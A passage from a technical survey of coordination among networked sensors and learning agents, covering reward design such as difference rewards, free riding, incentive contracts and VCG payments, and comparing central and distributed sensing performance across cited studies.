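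One remedy is to give a small local reward to any rover near an unobserved point, as *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* does in its version of the task. This draws rovers to the points, but three rovers receive as much for visiting three different points, which leaves W at zero, as for visiting one point together. In 2016 Aida Rahmattalabi, Kagan Tumer and others proposed D++, which adds imaginary copies of a rover and rewards it with the resulting rise in W divided by the number of copies. A lone rover at the point in the table would receive 5, because two copies would raise W from 0 to 10. D++ therefore rewards a rover for being in a useful place before its partners arrive.

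Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, instead reward rovers for what they add to the team's exploration. Each rover receives the team reward at the end of an episode, plus a bonus that the training program calculates in four steps:

1. A fixed random network compresses each rover's observation into four numbers. The numbers for all the rovers together describe the team's situation.
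2. The program makes a counterfactual version of the situation, in which one rover still has its observation from the previous step.
3. It counts how many of that rover's stored observations resemble its actual one (n) and how many resemble the counterfactual one (m).
4. It calculates the score ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

Aydeniz and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the rover's observation fits the team's joint behaviour. However, their published algorithm reverses the score's sign before converting it into a positive bonus of at most 5. If the counts n and m are 2 and 9, the bonus is 1.56; if they are 9 and 2, it is 0.23. As written, the algorithm therefore gives larger bonuses for unusual observations. A rover receives the bonus only when it comes within range of a point, and the program multiplies the bonus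 by that point's value.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers with two distant points and coupling factors of 3, 4 and 5. Rovers with the counterfactual bonus earned more than rovers that each received a bonus for the novelty of their own observations. A harder test had only one point and a team reward of either 0 or 1. The coupling factor equalled the team size, which ranged from three to six, so every rover had to be at the point at once. Rovers that sought individual novelty failed to observe the point, while those with the counterfactual bonus earned high rewards.

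A mixture of the two bonuses sped up learning in some of the easier tests, but its advantage shrank in the harder one. The best weight for individual novelty was 0.5 in tests where novelty alone had worked moderately well and 0.1 where it had failed. The comparison didn't include D++ or an ordinary difference reward, so it shows only that rewarding joint exploration can work better than rewarding each rover's exploration separately. Aydeniz and colleagues expect their estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

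### Central training, local action

No single rover could calculate this bonus, since it depends on what the whole team observes. Aydeniz and colleagues can use it because they train the rovers centrally. During training, a neural network called the critic receives the whole team's information and estimates how much reward will follow, which helps the rovers learn which actions are better. After training, the designer removes the critic, and each rover acts on its own observations. As with Neely's timetable, someone who can see the whole network has done part of the manager's work in advance.

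Liu and colleagues trained trackers in the same way. The trackers moved in a 100 m square, detected targets within 10 m and could exchange messages within 25 m. With the same kind of network, the difference reward led to better tracking than the shared reward. The trackers' total score was comparable to that of a central method that assigns agents one at a time without planning ahead. The policies were trained on up to 12 agents and targets, and worked on up to 48 without retraining.

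VISTA, the system for keeping a catalogue of orbiting objects, has no critic with extra information. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained one neural network that controls every sensor, though each sensor has its own memory. In the large simulations, all sensors receive the same reward at each step:

1 − (current average uncertainty) / (initial average uncertainty),

with a minimum of −1. The averages cover the whole catalogue. An earlier reward for each step's improvement taught the sensors little in large catalogues, because the improvements became tiny once the catalogue was in good condition.

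The table gives the average uncertainty in an object's position after five simulated hours with 12 sensors in orbit. The information-gain rule is a heuristic that favours the observation expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The older network is a recurrent design used in earlier studies of this task. Both networks were trained only on catalogues of 2,000 objects.

| Objects | VISTA | Information-gain rule | Older network |
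|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.085 km | 3.415 km | 12.567 km |
| 3,000 | 0.093 km | 21.358 km | 21.807 km |
| 5,000 | 0.818 km | 29.873 km | 27.738 km |

These results show that a dozen sensors can learn to work together from a shared reward, despite the noise. The amount of experience probably helped, since VISTA trained on 100 million simulated transitions and every sensor's experience improved the network they all used. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues did not test a difference reward, which might have needed less training. They compared VISTA with heuristics, a short look-ahead search and the older network, but not with a central optimum, so we don't know how far it falls short of a good central manager.

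The "local" observations that VISTA's sensors act on contain a lot of information about the network. Each sensor receives the current uncertainty and the time since the last observation for up to 60 objects from a common catalogue. It also receives every teammate's position and pointing direction, and whether that teammate observed an object in the previous step. The sensors never exchange plans, but they need links that keep the catalogue up to date. The late messages that make a central manager unreliable could therefore cause problems for VISTA too, but the simulator delivered all this information without delay or loss.

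It is also unclear how much the sensors use the information about their teammates. In a test with four ground sensors and 240 objects, pairs of active sensors chose different objects 98.3% of the time. Two sensors picking at random from the same 60 objects would differ equally often, so the figure alone does not show close cooperation. It is still a good result for sensors that concentrate on the most uncertain objects, since they are more likely to choose the same one. The reward in this test included a penalty for duplicate work, so the result is little evidence of what the simpler shared reward would have taught.

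The network's learned behaviour also depended on the orbits used in training. When Leiva-Vélez and colleagues changed the inclination of the objects' orbits in a test with one sensor, VISTA's final uncertainty was 69% higher than the information-gain rule's. They suggest training on a wider range of orbits.

Central training can also give agents a value for every combination of their actions, which separate learners lack. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves coordination. Two predators hunted two prey on grids of 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 cells. Each independent learner kept a table of values for its own five actions and learned from its own reward. Each central learner kept one table for a team's 25 joint actions and learned from the team's total reward. All the learners trained for 200,000 episodes.

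Central learning did worse in both roles. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to catch prey, and its prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. Atif and colleagues separated two of the causes in games where both teams used the same method. On the smaller grid, with predators and prey equally fast, sharing the reward lengthened the hunt by 3.3 steps, and the joint table added another 4.3.

How the agents used the joint table also mattered. In the main version, each agent chose the action with the highest average value across its partner's possible actions. This can fail even when the table is complete. In the 10-and-4 example, the table lists 14 for splitting up, but the first target averages 12 and the second averages 9. Both sensors therefore choose the first target and get 10 instead of 14.

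In another version, both predators carried out the best joint action in the table, which amounts to central management. On the smaller grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, it made the predators 6 to 15% slower. A likely reason is that the table was mostly empty. On 80 to 94% of their visits to a state on that grid, the predators had never tried the joint action rated best in the table. The problem would be far worse for 12 sensors that each choose one of 60 objects or idle, because they have more than 10^21 joint actions.

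This evidence against central learning has limits. One predator could catch prey alone, so the task did not require teamwork, and tables cannot generalise from one situation to similar ones as neural networks can. Atif and colleagues also found that, on the larger grid, a small programming change in how the independent learners chose between equally rated actions reversed which method was faster in four of six settings. Comparisons between separate learners and a learned central controller may therefore reflect the training more than the value of a manager.

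### Who calculates a counterfactual reward

Unless the agents pay one another, somebody has to calculate what the system objective W would have been without each sensor. No sensor can observe this value, because the sensor was present. In a simulator, the designer can calculate it with n + 1 evaluations of W per step, one for the whole team and one without each of the n sensors. The designer needs a formula for W, a record of what every sensor did, and a model of what would have happened if one of them had done nothing.

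When actions have lasting effects, it is difficult to model what would have happened without a particular agent. Valianti and colleagues delete one defender's detections for a single step and keep all the defenders where they were. But without that defender, its teammates might have moved differently. If it follows one intruder and so frees a teammate to find the other, it receives no credit for the second detection. Liu and colleagues add up such one-step contributions over the rest of an episode and describe the sum as a surrogate for the long-term objective.

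Sensors that continue to learn during a mission need the same information in the field. Calculating the reward for the rogue-drone task requires only a list of which defender detected which intruder, but the list has to be complete. If two defenders detect the same intruder and one report is lost, the other defender appears to be the only one that detected it and receives full credit of 1 instead of a difference reward of 0.

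If nobody has a formula for W, a neural network can learn to predict it from past results. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) tested this on rovers in a 10 × 10 grid. Rovers with exact difference rewards always learned to score highly, while those that relied on a learned model of the reward did less well. The paper attributes this to difference rewards requiring very accurate estimates. For example, if W is about 200 and one sensor adds 4, a 2% error in estimating W, with or without that sensor, is as large as the sensor's contribution.

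## Whether sensors with costs of their own will take part and report honestly

In most of the systems described so far, the designer of the reward also controlled the sensors. Changing the points that a drone earns in its software costs nobody anything. When the sensors are people's phones, radars from several navies or battery-powered nodes whose owners buy the batteries, the designer can still offer a reward, but each owner will compare it with costs that the designer did not choose and may not know.

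### Free riding

Suppose sensors A and B have different owners, who both use the same traffic map. Each measurement is worth 3 to each owner and costs 4 to the owner whose sensor takes it.

| A measures | B measures | A's owner | B's owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes | no | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | yes | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A's owner gains 1 by leaving A idle, which saves 4 and loses 3. The same is true for B's owner, so neither sensor measures and the total is 0 instead of 4. This is free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing. The loss grows with the group. If ten owners used the map, each measurement would be worth 30 in total, but nobody would spend 4 to take one.

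Both owners in this example know everything about the game, so more information would not help. A shared reward would make measuring worthwhile for the software, but an owner could replace the software.

Free riding is milder when one contribution is enough for everybody. *Static and Repeated Cooperative Games for the Optimization of the AoI* (Catania, Buratto and Perin, 2025) studies two sensors that report on the same physical process to one server. If neither sends an update, each loses an amount equal to the current age of information, which is the time since the timestamp of the latest update the server received. An update from either sensor resets the age, so a second one adds nothing. A sensor that sends an update incurs a private cost.

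When the information has an age of 10 and sending has a cost of 4, each sensor would rather send than let the information get older, but would prefer that the other send. A manager would have one of them send, for a total loss of 4. Without a manager, neither sensor knows whether the other will send. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each sends with probability 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Both then send 36% of the time, neither sends 16% of the time, and the expected total loss is 8.

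The age keeps growing while both stay silent, which limits the damage. With a cost of 4, the chance that neither sends is 64% at age 5, 16% at age 10 and 4% at age 20. Catania and colleagues also give each sensor a limited number of updates and a bonus for saving them. A sensor with G updates left is willing to send only once the age exceeds

θ = c + α ln((G + 1)/G),

where c is the sending cost and α the weight of the bonus. For c = 4 and α = 5, a sensor with eight updates left waits until age 4.6, and one with a single update left waits until age 7.5. In simulations of the repeated game, the average age was close to that of a central schedule with evenly spaced updates for most settings.

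A timetable agreed in advance could achieve the same result. Once the age exceeds the sending cost, the sensor whose turn it is gains by sending and the other gains by staying silent, so neither would benefit from breaking the agreement in that time slot. In the traffic-map game, by contrast, both owners would break any such agreement.

### Fifty devices and an incentive based on age

Buratto, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Minimization for Participatory Federated Learning in IoT Analyzed via Game Theory*, simulated a larger group of fifty devices that jointly train a program to classify images. In each round, the participating devices train on their own data and send the results to a server, which combines them. Training ends when the program has classified at least 73% of a set of test images correctly in three consecutive rounds. This closely resembles sensing, because every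 device benefits if the task ends early, but each must use its own energy to contribute.

Each device decides beforehand on a probability p of joining any given round, and the devices do not communicate. A device's payoff is

−(expected number of rounds) − γ log(1/p − 1/2) − c × p,

where c is the private cost of taking part and γ is the strength of the incentive. The expression 1/p − 1/2 is the device's own average age of information, here measured from the last round it joined. It is 3.7 rounds for p = 0.24 and 1.2 rounds for p = 0.6, so the incentive penalises devices that stay away for long.

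With c = 0, the centrally optimal participation probability p is about 0.61. The equilibrium is 0.24 without the incentive and about 0.6 with it. The price of anarchy, as a ratio of costs, is about 1.28 without the incentive (0.78 if the ratio is inverted) and close to 1 with it. Low participation also wastes energy, because devices that sit out a round still use power while they wait. Training took an average of 74.5 rounds and 1,072 watt-hours with p = 0.1, compared with 37.75 rounds and 682 watt-hours with p = 0.61.

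Buratto and colleagues describe the low participation as a tragedy of the commons, in which selfish users damage a shared resource, but this doesn't fit the case where c = 0. Without a cost or an incentive, all devices have the same payoff, so none can gain at the others' expense. They are in a poor equilibrium, like the sensors stuck at 11 in the earlier example with three targets. Noise in the data may have created this equilibrium. Training took an average of 45.5 rounds at p = 0.225, 51 at p = 0.25 and 46.75 at p = 0.3, and a curve fitted to such uneven results can have a dip that more runs would remove.

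Free riding appears once taking part has a cost. As c rises, participation without the incentive soon falls to zero, and the cost ratio grows without limit. With the incentive, participation also falls quickly but never reaches zero, because the penalty for never joining is infinite. With γ = 0.6, close to the study's value, a device with c = 10 would still join about 6% of rounds even if it ignored its effect on the training time.

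In the simulation, the incentive is a term in a formula. Real owners would need something of value, such as money or better service for frequent contributors. The server could easily manage this, since it only has to record when each device last contributed. But a device could earn the reward by sending worthless data on time.

### Paying for effort and accuracy

*Budget-Constrained Contract Design for Effort-Averse Sensors in Averaging Based Estimation* (Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni, 2015) studies sensors whose measurements improve with effort that the centre cannot observe. Under a flat fee, the simplest payment, each sensor does best by making no effort. Paying for claimed accuracy is no better, because a sensor can claim to be accurate without doing the work (Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2019, *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*).

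The contract that Farokhi and colleagues propose pays each sensor a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its measurement and the average of all measurements. Careful measurements tend to lie closer to the average, so they tend to be penalised less. Other sensors' errors change a sensor's expected payment but not the benefit of extra effort, so its best choice of effort doesn't depend on what the others do. The expected payment can be as low as the cost of the effort, which is the least that sensors would voluntarily accept. To set the terms, the centre has to know what effort costs and how much it improves a measurement. Farokhi and colleagues also assume that sensors report what they measured, and they do not rule out collusion. Sensors that all agreed to report the same number would avoid the penalty.

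Chen and colleagues allow for false reports. Each sensor reports its measurement and its best estimate of the true value, which combines the measurement with what everyone knew beforehand. The centre pays sensor i

g − b × (i's estimate − another sensor's measurement)².

The other measurement equals the truth plus independent noise, so a sensor predicts it best by reporting an honest estimate. Extra effort makes the prediction more accurate.

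For example, suppose two sensors measure a quantity whose variance is 1 before anyone measures it. Effort e reduces the variance of a sensor's measurement error to 1/e and costs e². The centre wants each sensor to choose e = 2, where a little more effort costs 4 per unit. The formulas of Chen and colleagues then give

b = 4 × (1 + 2)² = 36,

g = 36 × (1/3 + 1/2) + 4 = 34.

If the other sensor does as the centre wants, a sensor can expect the following:

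| Effort | Expected squared difference | Expected payment | Cost of effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 9 | −2 |

An effort of 2 is the best choice, and the payment just covers its cost. The centre never needs to learn the true value, but it must know the sensors' costs and the initial variance. The centre pays 8 in total, whereas four sensors with an effort of 1 each would provide the same overall accuracy for 4, because the cost rises with the square of the effort.

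The scheme is risky for owners because, even if both sensors do everything right, chance alone makes the difference large enough that a sensor owes the centre money in about 29% of cases. An owner who dislikes risk would want the average payment to be higher than the cost.

A more serious problem is that honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both sensors make no effort and always report zero, their reports agree perfectly. Each receives 34, and neither could earn more if it alone started measuring properly. Chen and colleagues propose a solution for cases where the centre has one honest sensor of known accuracy. The centre compares every estimate with that sensor's measurement, which makes honest effort the best choice whatever the others do. A single trusted weather station could therefore help to keep a network of private stations reporting honestly.

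Some sensor owners want the estimate to be wrong. *Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort, 2014) gives the example of a shop that reports false travel times so that a navigation app sends more drivers past it. In the paper's model, each sensor wants the estimate to equal the truth plus a private bias. When the sensors report simultaneously and their biases are independent, the model has an equilibrium in which adding sensors makes the estimate worse.

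Comparing two private sensors gives little protection against this, because a sensor's reported measurement affects only the other sensor's pay. Even a small private benefit would be reason enough to falsify the measurement. With a trusted sensor, the centre no longer needs the others' measurements, and a sensor loses money by reporting a false estimate. In the example, shifting the estimate by 0.1 would cost a sensor 0.36 on average, and shifting it by 0.5 would cost 9. A shop that expected to gain more than 9 from the larger shift might still report the false estimate.

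### Paying when costs are private

Unlike these contracts, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments do not require the centre to know the owners' costs. Owners report their costs, and the centre chooses the cheapest plan. It then pays each participant the amount that its presence saves the others, which is the marginal-contribution reward paid in money.

Suppose the centre needs one measurement, and three sensors could take it at costs of 4, 7 and 9. It chooses the first sensor and pays it 7, because the measurement would have cost 7 without that sensor. If the first sensor reported a cost of 6, it would still receive 7, and if it reported 8, it would lose the job. The second sensor could win the job by reporting 3, but it would then receive 4 for work that costs it 7.

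Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* that, in general, a participant cannot lower its net cost by reporting falsely. After payment, its net cost equals the total cost of the chosen plan, based on its own true cost and the others' reported costs, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. If the participant reports truthfully, the centre chooses the plan that minimises this total, so a false report cannot lower it.

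To get honest reports, the payer in the example spends 7 on work that costs 4. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. By its summary, no mechanism can combine the best group result with a balanced budget, willing participants and choices that form an equilibrium. VCG payments give up the balanced budget. They also require the centre to solve the whole assignment problem once with everyone and once without each participant, which means 101 problems for 100 sensors. Every sensor must also be replaceable, because if only one can see a target, the others cannot complete the task without it and the formula cannot set its payment.

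Xie and colleagues compare VCG payments with unit prices, where the centre announces a price for each unit of contribution and participants decide how much to provide. Unit pricing takes only one optimisation, but a participant can sometimes profit by reporting a false cost. They simulated four suppliers who shared congested roads, none of them closer to the customers than the others. Total payments under the two schemes differed by at most 4%, so the payer spent little extra to get truthful reports with VCG. Neither scheme includes a check on quality, so a sensor network would have to add a test of accuracy like the one Chen and colleagues propose.

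What the centre pays for also matters. *Collaborative Smartphone Sensing using Overlapping Coalition Formation Games* (Di, Wang and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways for a platform to pay phones. If the platform rewards each phone for its own contribution, even to a task that already has enough data, phones crowd into popular tasks, which repeats the mistake of full credit. If it instead pays a group of phones for the result of a task, a phone earns less by joining a crowded group. In the simulations, the platform got better results by paying groups. Both schemes had a best level of pay, below which too few phones took part and above which the payments cost more than the extra data was worth.

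### Incentives that agents learn

When there is no centre, or the centre does not know what to pay, several methods let learning agents reward one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns what rewards to give others by modelling how those rewards will change what they learn. One test, Cleanup, resembles the traffic-map game. Apples grow only if someone removes waste, but the agent that cleans has less time to pick them. With two agents, one learned to clean because the other, which only picked apples, rewarded it. Ordinary learning agents competed for the apples. In another test, some of the five agents had to pull a lever so that others could leave through a door, and the agents learned the best joint solution.

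In D3C, a method from Gemp and colleagues, agents share their rewards in a way that keeps the total unchanged. Suppose that each owner in the traffic-map game gives a share w of its result to the other. If A measures, its own result falls by 1 and B's rises by 3, before sharing. A therefore gains by measuring if 3w is more than 1 − w, that is, if w is more than a quarter. Agents find their shares by trial and error. Each starts by keeping its whole reward, tries a slightly different split for a while, and moves the opposite way if its results get worse. Gemp and colleagues report that this improved results for each agent and for the group in a prisoner's dilemma (a game with the same structure as the traffic-map game), in a road network where an extra road slows everybody down, and in several learning environments.

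Rewards can change during a mission, for example as a sensor ages. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, designed a method for this problem, called DRIVE. Suppose A measures and B does not, and that this has happened for some time:

1. B has received 3, at least as much as it expected, so it sends this figure to A.
2. A subtracts it from its own average reward of −1 and sends back the difference, −4.
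3. B adds −4 to its reward and A subtracts −4 from its own, which leaves B with −1 and A with 3.

The exchange swaps the two rewards. Measuring now brings a sensor 2 instead of −1 if the other measures, and 3 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. The swap still works if all the rewards become ten times larger. An earlier method, MATE, uses tokens of fixed value. In this game a token must be worth at least 1, but if the rewards grew tenfold, someone would have to reset its value to at least 10.

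Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of grid game. In one, two or four agents collect coins, and taking a coin of another agent's colour adds 1 to the taker's reward but subtracts 2 from the other agent's. In the other, twelve agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick them all. With constant rewards, agents using DRIVE cooperated about as well in the grid games as agents using MATE. Altmann and colleagues then made the rewards rise, decay, jump or fluctuate during training. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. MATE got worse in all but one of the tests with changing rewards, and the method that learns what rewards to give got worse everywhere except in the coin game with four agents.

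DRIVE depends on honest messages. In the traffic-map game, if B neither measured nor reported its reward, and A sent no message, B would keep 3 instead of the 2 it would get by measuring. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But those benefits are zero when both sensors measure, so an owner with money at stake would have good reason to keep quiet.

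Most of these tests use abstract social dilemmas rather than sensing tasks. They show that learning agents can overcome free riding, but not that peer rewards would lead a sensor to measure accurately or use up its battery for others. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It had agents reward one another for help in reaching unfamiliar situations, which could be useful to sensors searching for targets, but the test used a simple artificial environment and the agents needed a channel for messages.

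### Whether a payer is a coordinator under another name

If sensors need a centre that verifies their reports and pays them, critics can object that the centre is still a coordinator, since it collects information from every sensor and the incentives fail if the centre fails. Gemp and colleagues add that a central coordinator would have to ask all the agents about their preferences again whenever these changed. The usual reply is that the centre sets prices and leaves each owner to decide what to do.

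This reply is weak for VCG payments, because the centre works out a complete plan and pays only those who carry out their part. Xie and colleagues let participants calculate the plan together without revealing their costs, but the participants must coordinate explicitly, exchanging many messages before anyone acts. Unit prices leave more decisions to the owners, although the centre finds the right price by solving the joint problem.

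The reply is stronger for contracts and age-based incentives. The centre can set the terms long in advance and check the reports afterwards. A late message delays the payment, but no sensor has to wait before acting. For the same reason, these payments do not determine which sensor looks where. A network would still need a well-designed reward or a convention to stop two sensors from watching the same target.

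Checking reports against one another requires some duplication. In the 10-and-4 example, the sensors obtain 14 by watching different targets, but then their reports can't be compared. The centre could have both sensors watch the first target in a randomly chosen tenth of the rounds, which would lower the average from 14 to 13.6. To keep the same incentive, the penalties in those rounds would have to be ten times as large, making the scheme riskier for owners.

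The objection also compares the payer with a manager that has no need to pay. Di and colleagues use such a manager as their upper bound. It assigns tasks to phones without rewarding their owners, and they note that it could not exist in practice because the owners would refuse. Like the payer, a central manager of privately owned sensors would have to find out their costs, pay for their effort and check their data. Central management would therefore not remove the need for a payer, which comes from private ownership.

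## How large the gap is in direct comparisons

Several research groups have run a central and a distributed policy on the same sensing task. An early example is *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010), which studied radios that choose their own partners for detecting a transmitter. *Approximately Optimal Radar Resource Management for Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Tracking* (Van der Werk, 2021) simulated two radars that divide their time among six targets. *Distributed Online Learning for Coexistence in Cognitive Radar Networks* (Howard, Martone and Buehrer, 2022) studied radars that share frequency bands without exchanging messages. The table lists these and the other main comparisons by date. It gives the shortfall or, for studies that measured a cost, the extra cost.

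| Task and study | Agents | Reward or goal | What agents know of the others | Central baseline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum sensing, Saad and colleagues | up to 7 | own group's detection, less a charge for false alarms | positions, group members' results | exhaustive search | more misses, fewer false alarms |
| Same, with a 95% detection target | up to 7 | own group reaches the target | same | exhaustive search | up to 3.7 points |
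| Weather sensing, Lee and colleagues | 9 | marginal contribution | all choices, or only nearby ones | true optimum | 0.4–0.5%, or 3.1–11.3% |
| Coverage on batteries, *Comparison of Centralized and Decentralized Approaches in Cooperative Coverage Problems* | 3, then 6 | team coverage | local information; the charger sets a queue | near-optimal plan | 6.1%, then 3.7% |
| Radar time, van der Werk | 2 | low tracking uncertainty | nothing about plans | near-optimal joint search | cost 2 to 3 times as high |
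| Same | 2 | same | the other's last allocation | same | about 0 |
| Frequency bands, Howard and colleagues | 2 to 4 | own signal quality, 0 in a collision | only whether they collided | best assignment | tends to 0 |
| Track updates, Howard and colleagues | about 20 | fixed rule | list of own targets from the centre | greedy heuristic | below 0 |
| Radar or listening, Howard and colleagues | about 20 | fixed rule | target classes from the centre | learned controller | above 0 without delay |
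| Satellite positions, Feng and colleagues | 22 | marginal contribution | neighbours' plans | heuristic search | 0.8% |
| Rogue drones, Valianti and colleagues | 2, then 4 | shared reward | rough positions | optimum with known flight paths | 35.1%, then 19.5% |
| Same | 2, then 4 | marginal contribution | same | same | 27.2%, then 5.3% |
| Joining training rounds, Buratto and colleagues | 50 | own payoff, without or with an incentive | nothing | best participation rate | cost 28% higher, or about 0 |
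| Satellite scheduling, *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* | 108 | team score, through bids | all bids | heuristic scheduler | under 1% |

### Competition for a scarce resource

The 2020 coverage study examines agents that need the same charger at the same time. Three battery-powered agents monitor a rectangle of 600 by 500 units and share one charger, which takes one agent at a time. Each agent's probability of detecting an event falls with distance. The objective is the probability that at least one agent would detect an event, summed over the whole area.

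The central plan uses two formations, one for when all the agents are out and one for when an agent is charging. The agents move between formations together and rotate through every position, so each reaches the charger in turn. In the decentralised version, agents find good positions from local information and go to charge when they need to. If several need the charger at once, they go in order of priority, and those with lower priority must switch off their sensors while they wait.

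Over 1,000 seconds, average coverage was 177,815 under the central plan and 166,917 without it, a shortfall of 6.1%. With six agents, the figures were 262,946 and 253,278, a shortfall of 3.7%. The paper reports the second gap as 3.28% of the decentralised figure, but the correct percentage is 3.82%, so two digits were probably swapped.

A timetable might have shortened the queue, but a better reward would not have, because all the agents already had the same goal. The central plan assumes a known area, identical agents and predictable power use, and its timetable does not depend on anything that happens during the mission. An engineer could therefore install the timetable beforehand and let the agents follow it without a manager.

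Frequency bands are scarce in a similar way, because two radars that transmit in the same band interfere with each other. In the 2022 study, each radar picks a band for every pulse, nearly 10,000 times a second. Its reward is its own signal quality, or zero if it detects a collision.

Self-interest works well here because there are more bands than radars and the bands have the same ranking for every radar. A radar in a shared band gets no reward, so it gains by moving to any free band. A radar also gains by moving from a poor band to a better free one. The radars can therefore be at an equilibrium only when they occupy the best bands, one each, so the price of anarchy is 1.

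The simulations support this reasoning. Under the best learning rule, the average loss relative to the best assignment tended towards zero. A simpler rule, in which a radar changes band only after a collision, settled at a worse result because it stops at the first collision-free assignment. For example, if three bands are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to each of two radars, the simpler rule obtains a combined value of 1.33 on average, 22% less than the best possible 1.7.

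The result depends on the radars ranking the bands alike. Suppose radar A would score 10 in the first band and 9 in the second, radar B would score 10 in the first and 1 in the second, and the other bands are useless. If A has the first band and B the second, the total is 11. Neither radar would gain by moving alone, but swapping bands would raise the total to 19.

A good decision rule also helps more when capacity is scarce. Howard and colleagues varied the number of track updates that about 20 radars could send per interval from 0.3 to 3. At the lowest capacity, their distributed rule had nearly ten times less tracking error than a schedule that always picked the radars with the oldest updates. At the highest capacity, the two performed almost identically.

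### Overlapping views

Van der Werk's two radars can both see all six targets, so each has to decide how much of its time to give to targets that the other may be watching. Every 20 seconds, each radar divides its time so as to minimise the expected uncertainty in the targets' positions. The thesis compares three ways of doing this:

- Independent radars each plan as if they were alone.
- Distributed radars also plan separately, but each assumes that the other will repeat its last allocation.
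- A central planner tests the possible combinations of both radars' times for each target.

All three methods combine the radars' measurements, so they differ only in planning. Independent planning had two to three times the cost of central planning when the targets stood still, and more than twice the cost when they moved. Distributed planning had about the same cost as central planning.

The allocations help explain the difference. The table shows how much of its time each radar gave to one moving target that the first radar was better placed to watch.

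| Planning | First radar | Second radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 40% | 74% |
| Distributed | 77% | 1% | 78% |
| Central | 76% | 1% | 77% |

The target received about the same total time under all three methods. The independent radars did worse because they split the work, which left the second radar with less time for targets it could measure better. Counting the sensors observing each target would not reveal this kind of loss.

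The factor of two or three may overstate the loss, though. Depending on the method, the thesis calculates the cost from the combined measurements or from one radar's own prediction. If the cost for the independent radars left out each other's measurements, it would make their tracking look worse than it was. The effect could be large, because the reference measurement, at a range of 50 km, has a typical error of 5 m in distance but 1 km sideways, and a second radar in a different place can correct much of the sideways error.

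To close the gap, each radar only had to send six numbers every 20 seconds. With stationary targets, the distributed method also needed only 34 seconds of computing time on average, compared with 812 for the central planner. If a radar can give a target any of 100 amounts of time, the central planner has 10,000 combinations to consider per target with two radars and 100 million with four.

This small exchange also let the radars adapt to events that could not have been planned for in a timetable. When the second radar lost sight of two targets partway through a test, the first responded one update later and eventually gave them 88% of its time. But the method failed to settle when both radars stood in the same place. Both gave a lot of time to the most distant target, then cut back after learning what the other had done, and the cycle repeated. The same problem occurs in the 10-and-4 example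 when the two sensors switch targets at the same moment. Letting each radar change its plan only with some probability, as Bogdanović and colleagues do, might solve it.

### When the sensors and the manager want different things

A shortfall is harder to interpret if the independent and centralised systems maximise different objectives. Saad and colleagues studied radios that may use a channel only while its licensed owner is silent. A radio causes interference if it misses the owner's signal and wastes a free channel if it raises a false alarm. Radios can form groups that pool their results, and a group treats the owner as present if any member detects a signal. Larger groups therefore miss fewer signals but raise more false alarms.

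Each radio's payoff is its group's probability of detecting the owner plus

α² ln(1 − (Q/α)²),

where Q is the group's probability of a false alarm and α is the maximum allowed, 0.1. The second term is negative and falls steeply as Q approaches the limit. Groups merge if this leaves no member worse off and makes at least one better off. The central search instead minimises the average probability of a miss, and any false-alarm rate up to the limit costs it nothing.

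Suppose two radios each miss the signal 2% of the time and raise false alarms 5% of the time. Alone, each has a payoff of 0.977. If they merged and reported to each other without errors, they would miss only 0.04% of signals, but their false alarms would rise to 9.75% and their payoff would fall to 0.970. So they stay apart, although the central search would group them. The radios in the simulations also formed no groups when they observed for longer. Alone, they missed about 2% of signals, and the central search could still reduce misses by grouping them.

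With up to seven radios, the distributed scheme missed more signals than the central search but raised fewer false alarms. Whether it did worse overall depends on how much a false alarm matters. Saad and colleagues did not include a central search that maximised the radios' own payoffs, which would have shown how much of the difference came from self-interest.

The second version is easier to judge because both sides aim for the same target, a detection probability of at least 95%. A group that reaches the target stops looking for partners. In one example with 16 radios, five that were close to the owner's transmitter reached 95% alone, so they had no incentive to cooperate. Three others formed a group that reached only 89.5%, and no other radio would join them. But in tests with seven radios, the share that reached the target was at most 3.7 percentage points below the best possible. The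 comparison with an exhaustive search stops at seven radios because they can form only 877 different groupings, while 16 can form more than 10 billion.

### The number of agents

The coverage study's shortfall fell from 6.1% to 3.7% when the team doubled, but the larger team also had better equipment. Its charger was 2.5 times as fast, which gave each agent 25% more charging capacity, and its agents could move twice as fast.

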